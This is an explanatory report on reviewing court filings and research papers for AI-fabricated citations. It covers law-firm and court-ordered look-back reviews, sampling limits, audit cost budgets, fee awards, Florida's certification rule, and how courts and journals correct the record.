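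Suppose 20 of a report's 400 claims were important to the decision. The auditor checks all 20 and a random 100 of the other 380. If two of the 100 are wrong, the best estimate is about eight errors among the 380, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval goes up to about 27. The true range may be wider, because a single misread table can make every claim based on it wrong. The auditor should record the source of each claim and, when one turns out to be wrong, check every other claim that uses the same source.

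## Reviewing past work after one error is found

Someone who has cited one invented case in a filing may well have cited others, as the repeat offenders in Pfefferkorn's count had. A look-back review checks the earlier work of the person or office responsible. Whoever orders one has to decide which errors justify it, whose documents to read, how far back to go, who will read them and who will get the results. A law firm made most of these decisions in one American case from 2025, and a judge made them in another.

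### The Butler Snow review

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) describes how the law firm Butler Snow expanded its review after one of its partners, Matthew Reeves, added five false citations to two motions in *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama prison case. On May 16, 2025, Judge Manasco ordered the lawyers to explain themselves at a hearing five days later. By then the firm had checked its other filings in the case and nine filings from three other cases. It found no similar errors, but nine clean filings are consistent with an error rate as high as 28%.

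Another partner, William Lunsford, told the court that this was the only time in over a decade he had known Reeves to add a citation without checking it. Judge Manasco noted that Lunsford had described no investigation to support this and, by his own account, assumed other people checked citations.

After the hearing, the firm widened the review to every filing on which any of five named lawyers had appeared since April 1, 2023, the day the lawyers on the case joined the firm. The review covered Alabama's federal courts and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court above them. Butler Snow (2025) reported the results to the court on June 2, 12 days after the hearing. Of 52 dockets, 40 contained substantive citations, and the firm's own lawyers checked every citation in those 40. The firm also hired a second firm, Morgan Lewis, to check the same 40 dockets by its own methods. Morgan Lewis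 had 28 lawyers check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings. They found no fabricated citations and no real sources cited for something those sources did not support.

### Was it an isolated event?

Butler Snow told the court that the false citations were "an isolated event". The same filing also made a narrower claim, that the two motions appeared to be the only such filings by these lawyers in Alabama's federal courts. The review supports the narrower claim much better, because it covered only five of the firm's more than 350 lawyers nationwide and left out state courts and federal trial courts in other states. The day after the hearing, Lunsford was due at a hearing in a Georgia federal case that the review did not cover.

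The firm's definition of a false citation also narrows the result. Its own reviewers counted a citation as false if the source did not exist, or if the legal point "appeared to have been invented by artificial intelligence". They did not count likely human errors, so they had to guess where an error came from before deciding whether to count it. One of the five original citations shows how hard that can be. The motion cited *United States v. Baker*, at volume 539, page 937, on a party's right to demand evidence. A real decision of that name begins at volume 529, page 987, so a reviewer might blame two typing errors. But the real *Baker* is about a criminal sentence.

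The June filing does not give the number of errors that reviewers attributed to people. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that the review found no other incorrect case references, which is a broader claim than the firm made. A wrong volume number would make a reference incorrect but would not meet the firm's definition.

The review covered all 330 filings, so there is no sampling error in its result for those filings. Sampling error does matter if someone uses the result to judge the same lawyers' work elsewhere, such as in the Georgia case, because the 330 filings are then a sample, and not a random one. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 330 filings is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.9%. If a lawyer who trusts a chatbot tends to do so throughout a case, the 40 dockets are the better unit to count, and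 the limit is about 7%.

Even 0.9% may be too low a limit for Reeves. He told the court that he began using AI products in about March 2024, 11 months into the 26 that the review covered. If the lawyers filed at a steady pace, only about 190 of the 330 filings date from after he started, which raises the limit to 1.6%. Lunsford also said that Reeves rarely added citations to other lawyers' drafts, so other people probably supplied most of the 2,400 citations. The ones Reeves added himself would be much better evidence of his habits, and the firm could have identified many of them by comparing successive drafts.

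A complete count can still be wrong if the readers miss errors. The June filing does not report any test of how many false citations either team would catch. Having two teams helps. If each had an 80% chance of catching a particular false citation, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 4% of the time. The figure is probably lower for an invented case, which is easy to expose. If each team would catch a subtle misrepresentation half the time, both would miss it 25% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and more often if they tend to overlook the same kind of error.

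Butler Snow also chose the scope and paid Morgan Lewis. The result may still be accurate, since a Morgan Lewis partner swore to it and an opponent could recheck the briefs on the public dockets. But the second team read only the 40 dockets that the first team had selected, so it could not have found a citation in the other 12. Butler Snow could easily have removed that weakness by having Morgan Lewis draw up its own list of dockets.

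There is therefore good evidence that these five lawyers filed no other invented cases in the courts the firm searched. The evidence on misrepresented sources is weaker, and there is almost none about the rest of the firm. This was enough for Judge Manasco to decide whether to suspend three of the lawyers from practising in her district. She wrote that the two reviews had reassured her that other courts and cases did not need the protection of a suspension.

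### A review ordered by a judge

In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, an age discrimination suit in Mississippi, the judge set the terms of the review. According to LexBlog, the plaintiff's lawyers had filed a brief that cited one non-existent case and misrepresented three others. An associate named Jane Watson had researched the brief with the chatbot Grok. *Lazy and Sanctioned*, a legal blog post, recounts the history and quotes the judge's order of December 19, 2025.

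The firm had a warning six months before the judge noticed the errors. In March 2025 an opposing lawyer in another case asked the associate about discrepancies in her work, and the firm blamed unchecked AI output. She and the two partners took a course on AI and ethics, and the firm banned outside AI tools. The judge found that the associate had broken the ban consistently from the start. The firm began reviewing its filings only after the judge demanded an explanation in September. If it had started in March and then spot-checked her new briefs, it might have discovered that she was breaking the ban.

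The firm's review found ten cases with unverified or inaccurate citations, but it was still incomplete at the hearing. Despite almost six weeks to prepare, one partner was still learning of new cases that morning. According to *Lazy and Sanctioned* (2025), the judge also caught a misstatement by the firm about the other cases, because she personally knew of "at least five" in her district.

A list like the judge's is a ready-made test of a look-back review. If all five of her cases were among the firm's ten, the review had probably found most of the affected cases. If none were, it had missed at least a third of them (five out of 15).

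The judge removed all three lawyers from the case and told the firm to audit "all substantive filings" that the associate had signed in that role. The audit report had to list every case in which she had signed a filing, every fictitious citation or misrepresented decision, and what the lawyers had done to correct each case. The firm had dissolved by then, but each of the three lawyers still had to certify under oath that they had reviewed all her filings.

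One summary, *AI Sanction Cases Archive*, describes the audit as covering filings "in this case", a much smaller scope that would have left out all the other affected cases.

| | Butler Snow | *Billups* |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the first error | The opposing lawyers | The judge |
| Whose work | Five named lawyers | One associate |
| Which courts | Alabama's federal courts and the Eleventh Circuit | Any court where she had signed a filing |
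| How far back | April 2023, when the lawyers joined the firm | When she became an associate |
| Who checked | The firm, then Morgan Lewis | The associate and the two partners |
| What counted as an error | Invented sources and legal points that looked AI-generated; Morgan Lewis also looked for real sources that did not support the point | Fictitious citations and misrepresented decisions |

The *Billups* audit has a better definition, since the lawyers have to report any false citation, whatever its origin. The audit's weakness is that it relies on the people who failed to check the first time. The oath gives them a strong reason to be thorough, but it can't make them better at spotting errors.

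Defining the scope by signature also leaves a gap. The associate joined the firm as a legal assistant in 2023 and qualified as a lawyer in September 2024. Any research she did in between would have gone out under someone else's name. Nothing published suggests that she used AI then, but if she did, an audit of the filings she signed could not detect it.

Courts may punish an incomplete report separately from the original error. In the Illinois case *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (December 2025), much of the sanctions order concerned the lawyers' failure to identify and disclose all their errors, according to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. But lawyers have less reason to report everything if each new discovery brings a new penalty. MLex's *Miss. Judge Declines New Sanctions Over AI Citations* reports that a Mississippi judge considered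 the previous year's sanctions sufficient punishment for separate AI errors from around the same time. That approach makes it safer for lawyers to disclose all their errors.

### From one worker to an office

An Australian child protection agency extended its review beyond the person who made the first known error. In September 2024, Victoria's privacy regulator reported that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to draft a court report. The child's father had allegedly used a doll for sexual purposes, but the report presented the doll as a sign that the parents provided suitable toys. The agency then reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit and found 100 with signs that staff might have used ChatGPT.

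AI may have been used in the 100 cases, but someone would still have had to compare each document with the case file to find any false statements. The regulator also reported that nearly 900 of the department's employees had visited ChatGPT's website in the second half of 2023. Records of such visits can help an employer decide whose work to read first, though they miss anyone who used a personal phone.

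### When to widen a review and when to stop

Reviewers should choose which past work to check based on how the error got into the document, because the person who signed it may have had little to do with the error. The *AI Sanction Cases Archive* describes a Nevada property case in which a lawyer admitted that his paralegal had used AI to produce five invalid authorities. A review of only the lawyer's own drafting might find nothing, and it would miss any work the paralegal did for other lawyers.

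False citations can also spread by copying. Lunsford told the Alabama court that his team often reused passages from earlier briefs. In *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a Colorado suit, the original complaint, an amended version and a proposed third version all contained fictitious cases or other legal errors. Searching the whole office's files for each known false citation takes minutes and can find copies in the work of people who never used a chatbot.

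These rules would suit most offices:

1. The office starts a review when it confirms an invented source, an invented quotation or a serious misrepresentation. A typing error is not enough.
2. Reviewers find out who added the false material, and read everything that person worked on since they could first have used the tool.
3. If another error came from a different person, a shared template or a shared assistant, the review extends to all the work from that source.
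4. If errors turn up under several signers, the office's own checks have failed, and reviewers draw a random sample from everyone else's work.
5. Reviewers stop only when they finish a stage whose size they fixed in advance.

The last rule matters because AI use can be sporadic. Reeves's two motions were five days apart in more than two years of filings. Someone who worked backwards from them and stopped after 20 clean filings would have learned very little about the filings before those.

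Suppose a government law office has filed 2,000 briefs since ChatGPT's release, and a judge finds an invented case in one of them. The lawyer who wrote that brief wrote 80 of the 2,000. Reviewers read all 80 and find a second invented case, which a paralegal had added. The paralegal also worked on 150 briefs for other lawyers, so the reviewers read those and find four more briefs with invented cases, signed by three lawyers. None of the three had caught the errors, so the reviewers extend the review to the whole office.

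| Stage | Briefs read | Bad briefs found | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's briefs | 80 of 80 | 2, including the first | Read the paralegal's other work |
| The paralegal's other briefs | 150 of 150 | 4 | Sample the rest of the office |
| Everyone else's briefs | 300 of 1,770, at random | 0 | Stop |

The office can now report six bad briefs and say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 16 remain among the 1,470 it did not read. This limit holds only if the readers catch every false citation, so the office should test the readers with planted errors. It should not report six out of 530 as its error rate, because it chose the first 230 of the briefs it read on suspicion.

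If the sample had contained one bad brief, the best estimate would have been about six bad briefs among the 1,770, with a 95% interval reaching about 33. An office that wants to correct its record should then read the remaining 1,470. It should set that rule before drawing the sample, when nobody knows how much work it will create.

The office should also reopen the review if an outsider finds a false citation in a brief it had cleared. The *Billups* judge made such reports more likely by telling all parties to flag AI misuse, and cautioned the school district's lawyers for not doing so. Because the first readers missed the false citation, different people should reread a random sample of the cleared briefs before the office relies on the rest.

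## What an audit costs and who pays

Most of the money in a large audit goes to paying people to check citations that turn out to be sound. The total covers listing and obtaining the filings, running the checking program, having people judge what it flags, and following up on the errors they confirm.

Cost = (F × a) + (C × m) + (C × q × t × w) + (B × r)

F is the number of filings, and a is the cost of listing and obtaining each one. C is the number of citations, m is the machine cost per citation, and q is the share that the program flags. A person spends t hours on each flag at an hourly cost of w. B is the number of filings with confirmed errors, and r is the cost of following up each one.

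### A budget for 40,000 filings

Suppose a court uses a program to audit the 40,000 briefs from the sampling example, 550 of which contain false citations. Each brief has ten citations, and the bad briefs average 2.5 false ones, so 1,375 of the 400,000 citations are false. The program is as accurate as Claude Code was on the LePhantomCite test, catching 62.8% of false citations and wrongly flagging about 6.4% of sound ones. The readers who check the flagged citations cost $60 an hour and spend ten minutes on each.

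| Stage | Quantity | Assumed cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing and access | 40,000 briefs | One minute of staff time each | $40,000 |
| Machine checking | 400,000 citations | 20 cents each | $80,000 |
| Judging false alarms | 25,500 flags | Ten minutes each | $255,000 |
| Judging correct flags | 860 flags | Ten minutes each | $8,600 |
| Follow-up | 450 briefs | Three hours each | $81,000 |
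| Total | | | $464,600 |

False alarms take up more than half the budget. The machine cost would have to more than triple, to about 64 cents a citation, to equal the cost of the false alarms.

The 20 cents is an assumption, but the number of searches comes from tests by Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt and Claude Code averaged 15.4 tool calls. The excerpts in the full data set contain about 3.5 citations each, so an agent needs four or five steps per citation, or nearly two million steps for this archive.

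A program that catches more errors can cost far more to use. If GPT-5 were as accurate as it was on the same test, it would give the court about 159,000 false alarms, which would cost $1.6 million to judge. It would catch about 300 more false citations than Claude Code, and each extra catch would add roughly $4,500 in reading costs.

The cheapest improvement is to spend less time on easy flags. If readers could clear half of them in two minutes each with a Westlaw search, the court would save about $106,000, more than the whole machine budget. A simple CourtListener lookup without an AI agent would cost almost nothing, but it failed to find about 10% of the citations in Liu and colleagues' older briefs. At that rate, readers would have to check about 41,000 citations, and the lookup would not check any quotations.

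The budget leaves out a check for what the program missed. Having readers check a random sample of 5,000 unflagged citations would add about $50,000.

A court that only wants to know how common the errors are can spend less by reading a sample. Reading the 2,100 briefs needed for a margin of error of half a percentage point, without any program, would take one reader 3,500 hours and cost $210,000. Reading all 40,000 would cost $4 million and require checking about 167 times as many citations as the 28 Morgan Lewis lawyers checked for Butler Snow.

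Outsiders pay more for access. At PACER's current price, 40,000 briefs of 25 pages each would cost $100,000. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases routinely charge up to $100 a query. Looking up every flag at that price would cost $2.6 million, so an auditor needs a flat-rate subscription or a free database.

### What Los Angeles found in its own files

The best measurements of how courts check routine documents come from debt cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines default judgments, which a court grants when the person sued doesn't respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles receive up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

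The researchers re-examined 188 cases, filed in 2023 or 2024, in which the court had granted judgment to a company that buys old debts. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented judgment, such as a suit filed too late or missing evidence. In 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. Because the sample was small, the true rate of major defects could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. At 4%, 30,000 judgments a year would include 1,200 that should not have been granted.

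People had approved every document, though Worledge and colleagues did not examine whether AI had written any of them. An audit only for fabricated citations would have passed these cases, even though a judgment for a debt too old to enforce can do more harm than a bad citation. An auditor who opens thousands of files should expect to find ordinary errors like these and decide beforehand how to report them. Otherwise, if the audit finds no fabricated citations, the court may assume the records have no other errors.

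The audit itself was fairly cheap. Three research assistants read each of the 188 cases, and each reading took an average of 14.1 minutes. That is about 133 hours, or $8,000 at the budget's hourly rate, plus the cost of designing the rules and training the readers.

Worledge and colleagues then tested whether AI could help. They trained 66 law students and gave each one 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. Some students worked alone, while the others used a program built on GPT-4.1 that recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the passages behind it.

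On average, the assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time. On single requirements, they made up to 62% fewer errors and worked up to 34% faster. The program helped most where students had to search many pages for a date, an address or an amount. Errors fell by only 5% when students had to judge whether the company had asked for more than it originally claimed.

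The average time saving would cut about $68,000 from the budget if it applied to citation flags. It may not, because the students did a different task and had less experience than court staff.

The students also raised many false alarms. When they rejected a case because of the debt's recorded balance, they were right only 30% of the time without the program's help and 57% of the time with it. An auditor therefore needs a second reader to check any citation that the first reader calls false, and the budget includes this under follow-up.

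### Judges, opponents and volunteers

Even when nobody audits the records, people spend a lot of time on false citations. According to UIC Law Library, the judges in *Whiting*, a Sixth Circuit case, had to verify each citation individually. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes a judge in Laredo, Texas, who wrote that her court had "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". Another judge, in New York, had to research sanctions for AI misuse when he should have been settling a routine point of procedure.

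Opponents have a better chance of getting their money back. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* quotes the July 2026 order in *In re Rosslyn2016*, a Texas bankruptcy case in which opposing lawyers and paralegals claimed $29,877 for 44.6 hours. At that rate, about $670 an hour, a ten-minute check would cost $112, compared with $10 in the court's budget.

Other awards vary widely. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes one from the Oregon Court of Appeals, and the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports another from a federal court in Valdosta, Georgia. *Tesla awarded sanctions where opposing party cited AI-generated cases in discovery briefing* (internetcases) describes a request by the carmaker that falls at the low end.

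| Case | Fees | What the opponent faced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ByoPlanet*, Florida | Over $85,000 | Repeated false citations in related suits | UIC Law Library |
| *Heimkes*, Alabama | Over $55,000 | Several filings with fabricated citations | UIC Law Library |
| *Rosslyn2016*, Texas | $29,877 | Errors that took the judge seven pages to list | UIC Law Library |
| *Medical Buyer's Group*, Georgia | $10,000 | Briefs with non-existent cases | *AI Sanction Cases Archive* |
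| *Williams v. Honl*, Oregon | Just over $8,000 | One appeal brief and the court's inquiry into it | Barago |
| Contract suit in Valdosta, Georgia | Almost $6,500 | Nine fake cases | Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Suit against Tesla, Florida | $1,096 requested | More than five hours' work on several motions | internetcases |

These sums are a poor guide to the cost of checking a citation because they also cover writing to the court about the errors and, often, arguing over sanctions. They also depend on how the offending lawyer behaves. The Florida lawyer kept citing invented cases after an opponent pointed out the problem, according to the sanctions order in *ByoPlanet International, LLC v. Johansson*, and he used unchecked AI output in eight related cases. Before the hearing, the Georgia lawyer withdrew his bad citations, checked the rest and asked his opponents what they had spent, as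 the judge noted in *Medical Buyer Group v. Pence* (2025).

Headline figures can combine fees and fines. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports a total that includes both for an Oregon case. Awards also may not be paid on time. In November 2025, two of the opponents in the *ByoPlanet* suits told the court that the lawyer had missed a 90-day deadline to pay them $36,663, according to Law360's *Byoplanet International, LLC v. Knecht* (2025).

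Opponents who miss the errors may receive no money. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 but made the fine payable to the court, because the other side hadn't noticed the fabricated citations. Barago also describes a New York case in which one defendant asked for fees only after others had found the fabricated citations. The judge refused because nothing showed that this defendant's lawyer had spent time on them.

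That gives lawyers a reason to check, but only successful searches pay. If 1.4% of briefs are bad, as in the budget, an opponent would have to check about 73 briefs to find one. At 100 minutes a brief and the Texas hourly rate, that would cost about $81,000. A careful lawyer would do much of this reading anyway.

Volunteers do some of the remaining work. In September 2025, Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day to his database of court decisions. By December he was adding five or six, and he told Bloomberg Government that it was "really starting to feel a bit too much". Courts, journalists and researchers use his list, so institutions that rely on it should consider helping to fund it.

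### Moving the cost to filers

The simplest way to spare judges and opponents the work of checking citations is to make filers check their own. On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) expanded what people promise when they sign a court filing. Since June 15, they have also promised that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". After giving the signer a chance to respond, judges may punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

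The rule applies whether or not anyone used AI, so nobody has to work out whether a chatbot wrote a sentence before enforcing it. Several Florida circuits had set their own requirements for filers to disclose AI use and certify their documents. The supreme court barred such local requirements, so filers now have only one rule to learn.

Signers promise only that, to the best of their knowledge, their filing has good grounds. The new promise about citations has no such limit, so an honest typing error could breach it, though judges don't have to impose a penalty. It is unclear whether a lawyer who gives a real case's correct name and number but misstates what the court decided has "accurately cited" it.

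The Florida rule doesn't fund audits of older filings. It may make future audits cheaper if filers take it seriously, because there will be fewer errors to follow up. It won't reduce the main cost, which is checking false alarms, because a program will flag just as many sound citations as before.

Free access to case law would reduce that cost by filling the database gaps that lead programs to flag genuine citations. If courts published every decision with a permanent, free citation number and page or paragraph numbers, programs could confirm more citations on their own. Canadian lawyers already fund a free database, CanLII, through their professional bodies. For older American decisions, someone would still have to match commercial publishers' citation numbers to the free copies.

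A third option is to charge offenders. In the example, dividing the $464,600 among the 450 bad briefs the court finds would make the levy about $1,030 per brief. But self-represented litigants filed most of those briefs. If only lawyers paid, the levy would be about $3,800 for each of their bad briefs, within the $1,500 to $5,000 range that a New York judge in April 2025 called typical for sanctions over such errors.

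Money from a levy arrives only after the court has paid for the audit, and some offenders won't pay, as in *ByoPlanet*. A levy would also give the court a financial reason to classify doubtful citations as false, so a court that wanted one should have someone with no stake in the money decide which citations are false.

### The burden on self-represented litigants

People without lawyers still made up about 60% of Charlotin's American cases in June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They are also the least able to check a citation. Liu and colleagues point out that many cannot afford commercial databases and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. They argue that if courts simply raise penalties, these litigants may stop using AI, although they have the most to gain from it. If litigants need a paid database to use AI safely, hiring a lawyer could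 be cheaper.

One reply is that the duty to check citations is not new. In *In re Bryant*, a North Carolina bankruptcy court wrote that "even unrepresented litigants are required to independently verify" that the cases they cite exist and support their point. If they don't check, the other side has to, and it may have no lawyer or money either.

Courts can also enforce the duty gently. The *Bryant* court imposed no penalty because the debtors had apologised and withdrawn some filings. It suggested that in future it might require them to attach printouts of the cases they cite, which would immediately expose an invented case. In *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending*, a Colorado court struck filings with false citations but also sent the plaintiffs to a free legal clinic for help with research. The *AI Sanction Cases Archive* summarises both cases.

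These replies are convincing for invented cases, because a free lookup will find most reported decisions and a litigant can leave out a case that doesn't turn up. They are less convincing for decisions available only on Westlaw or Lexis, and for checking whether a later court has overturned a decision, which CourtListener doesn't show. Leniency also depends on the judge, and Florida's list of possible penalties is the same for everyone. A fairer rule would let self-represented litigants correct a first error without penalty and give the public free access to a commercial database at the courthouse.

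### Earlier mass reviews

Courts and governments have reviewed old records before, for more serious reasons. For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope and sometimes overstated in court how strongly a match pointed to the defendant. In 2012 the Justice Department and the FBI began re-examining cases from before 2000, when DNA testing of hair became routine. They identified nearly 3,000 cases in which an examiner might have testified or written a report linking a hair to someone.

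By March 2015, reviewers had examined about 500 cases. In 268 of them, prosecutors had used an examiner's testimony against the defendant at trial, and the reviewers found erroneous statements in 257 of those, or 96%. An error in the testimony didn't prove that the defendant was innocent, since there was often other evidence.

Much of the delay came from finding the records. Police and prosecutors had not answered requests for transcripts or other information in about 700 cases. An earlier review of work by 13 FBI laboratory examiners had gone even more slowly. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2014 that the FBI had taken almost five years to identify 64 defendants on death row whose cases those examiners had handled. In the budget for 40,000 briefs, listing and access cost only $40,000 because the court already holds electronic copies. A state court with paper files in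 many buildings should expect to spend a much larger share of its budget finding them.

The FBI's 2015 announcement of the hair results gave no total cost, but some figures are available from a Massachusetts drug laboratory scandal. After the chemist Annie Dookhan admitted falsifying tests, a team led by the lawyer David Meier spent 11 months identifying more than 40,000 people whose cases she might have affected. The state set aside $30 million for the response, about $750 a person, compared with less than $12 a brief in the citation budget. In 2017 the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 cases.

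The difference comes mainly from the follow-up. The Massachusetts money had to cover lawyers and court hearings as well as the search for affected people, while the citation budget covers only three hours per bad brief. If one in ten of the 450 bad briefs led to a new hearing costing $10,000, the hearings would add $450,000 and almost double the audit's total cost.

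## Correcting the record

Confirming that a claim is false doesn't remove it from use. The remaining work has five steps:

1. The institution tells the author what is wrong and allows time for an answer.
2. Someone judges whether the error affected a decision or a conclusion.
3. The author or the institution corrects the document.
4. The institution tells the people who relied on it.
5. The institution marks the original so that later readers will see the correction.

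### A correction that failed

*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) shows how a quick correction can go wrong. In this Delaware Court of Chancery case, about whether the defendants had to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees in advance, a lawyer deleted quotation marks but kept the false law. Vice Chancellor Lori Will described what happened in an order issued on July 1.

The plaintiffs' lawyer filed the brief on January 22, and five days later the defendants pointed out invented citations and quotations. The next day he admitted using a generative AI tool, blamed a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that the people who run a company nearly always have a financial stake in its success. *Perconti* is about spending company money for personal benefit and contains no such idea. When the defendants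 objected again, the lawyer insisted that his authorities were real and supported his arguments, and complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the judge. Will replied that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations.

In November she ordered him to pay the court $2,500, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. He had chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was using a search tool the firm had not approved for general use. Will spared the firm because it had a written policy on checking AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

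To correct the brief properly, the lawyer would have had to compare each false sentence with the decision it cited, then rewrite the sentence to match, find a case that supported it, or drop the argument. The defendants also reported similar problems in the plaintiffs' earlier briefs, which correcting this one would not have fixed. An institution that receives a corrected document should have someone check it as if it were new.

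### Notice and a chance to answer

Delaware's rules allow a judge to impose sanctions only after giving the lawyer notice and a reasonable opportunity to respond. An auditor should give an author the same notice and opportunity even when no penalty is likely, because the author may have a copy of a source the checker couldn't find. The notice should include the disputed passage, the searches the checker ran and the reason for calling the claim false.

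Will's questions to the lawyer in *Leiske* are a good model. She asked who had typed the prompts, how the output got into the brief, which tools the staff had used to check it, and why the false propositions remained after the correction. She gave him and the firm two weeks to answer under oath.

The notice should cover every error, including any that an opponent missed. In a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the opposing side flagged one false quotation in a motion, but the judge found eight misused or misquoted authorities. If the judge had relayed only the opponent's complaint, the lawyers could have fixed that quotation and left the other errors in place.

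Auditors also need to check any correction they are given. According to an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a lawyer called a wrong citation "clerical, not substantive" and attached the case he said he had meant. That case came from a different court and year than the one he had cited, and it did not contain the phrase he had quoted either.

### Whether the error mattered

Editors disagree about how much one invented reference discredits a paper. In a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They write that authors take responsibility for the whole paper and that retractions might make others check their references. Some readers of Retraction Watch go further and treat one invented reference as proof that the authors cannot be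 trusted on anything else.

David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on the reference's role in the paper. Topaz, who led the audit, agrees. He would retract a paper whose conclusions depend on invented sources, citing one in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. If only one or two incidental references are invented, he prefers a correction.

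Bauchner and Rivara's rule would require retracting all 2,810 papers in the audit. Topaz's rule would probably lead to far fewer retractions, because about 91% of the papers have only one or two fabricated references. But the number of fabricated references is only a rough guide to their importance, since a single invented study may be the sole support for a recommended dose. References matter most in review articles, where the cited studies are the evidence, and reviews in the audit had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers.

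Topaz's rule is better for correcting the record, because retracting a sound experiment over a stray invented reference in its introduction would remove good evidence. Bauchner and Rivara's rule is a stronger deterrent and much easier to apply, since an editor doesn't have to decide what the conclusions depend on. A journal could get some of the same deterrence by publishing a correction for every invented reference, however minor.

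In court, the equivalent question is whether the judge relied on the false authority. In *Leiske*, the plaintiffs won in February despite the bad brief, and the judge left that ruling in place while she considered what to do about the lawyer. If an order doesn't mention the false authority, an auditor should still compare its reasoning with the brief, because a judge can adopt an argument without citing the case behind it.

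### What each institution can do

| Record | Milder remedy | Stronger remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A corrected version | The judge strikes it or denies the request it makes | A judge may already have relied on it |
| Court order | A corrected order | The court cancels it and holds a new hearing | Time limits and the interest in finality |
| Government report | A corrected version with a list of changes | Withdrawal | Decisions based on the report stay in force |
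| Journal article | A correction notice | Retraction | Copies and later citations remain |
| Preprint | A new version | Withdrawal | Earlier versions usually remain available |

Judges have some discretion over how to handle false citations in briefs. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock*, Vice Chancellor Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery denied a motion containing false citations "with prejudice", so the litigant could not make the same request again. She imposed no penalty but required him to include a certificate about AI use with future filings.

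Orders are harder to undo because people act on them. Someone may remarry after a divorce or spend the money from a judgment. In American federal courts, Rule 60 allows a judge to reopen a final judgment because of a mistake or an opponent's misrepresentation, but the losing side usually has to ask within a year. Fraud on the court has no fixed deadline, but it is much harder to prove than carelessness. An audit of filings from 2023 would therefore find many errors too late for the ordinary remedy. Auditors have good reason to start with recent orders and to tell both sides promptly, since the losing side has to decide whether to ask.

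In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia reviewed an order that was still open to appeal. A couple had divorced in 2022 after the husband notified his wife by publishing an announcement instead of having the papers delivered to her. She had moved to Texas and argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused to reopen the divorce, in an order that cited two cases that do not exist.

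The hearing had no transcript, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The invented cases rebutted that presumption. The appeal judges could not properly review the order, so they cancelled it and required a new hearing. They did not decide whether the wife was right about the announcement, and the divorce stood in the meantime.

Georgia's supreme court used the same remedy in a murder case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). A trial judge had used a prosecutor's brief that cited non-existent cases when denying a convicted woman a new trial. The supreme court cancelled the denial and sent her request back to the trial court. A new hearing is a good compromise between accuracy and finality because it replaces the faulty reasoning without assuming that the result was wrong.

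A government agency can replace a report on its website in minutes, but that doesn't change any decision based on the report. American courts consider only an agency's original reasons for a decision, as in *Hennepin*, so an agency with better evidence has to decide again. If the decision was a regulation, the agency normally has to invite public comment first. South Africa could withdraw its AI policy easily because it was still a draft. If a report stays in use, its list of changes should give each old footnote, its replacement and the sentence the footnote supports, which ENISA's list did not do.

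Journals can also publish an expression of concern, a public warning about a paper still under investigation. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, recommends one when a credible concern will take several months to resolve, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. These notices would suit an audit that has flagged hundreds of papers and is waiting for authors to reply, provided a person has checked each flag.

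*Scientific Misconduct*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, says that a retracted article should stay public with a clear label. The 2019 version of COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* adds that the notice should be free to read, link to the article, and state who is retracting it and why. Courts and agencies could adopt the same practice. If a court deletes a brief that cites an invented case, someone who later finds that case in another document can't trace where it came from.

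### How few papers anyone has corrected

When Topaz's team did its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing. They had acted on about 45. No later count appears to have been published.

Many of the papers were new, which left their publishers little time to respond. If the archive grew at a steady rate, about three-quarters of the affected papers came out in the 14 months before the audit. But even if all 45 actions were on the 700 or so older papers, publishers had acted on only about 6% of them.

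Publishers' policies mostly deal with new manuscripts. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends papers back to their authors if they contain doubtful references, and usually rejects a paper if such references make up more than a small share or seriously affect its integrity. PLOS was exploring software to screen references across its journals. It does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent and is for the author's institution to judge. Five other large publishers did not reply before the article's deadline.

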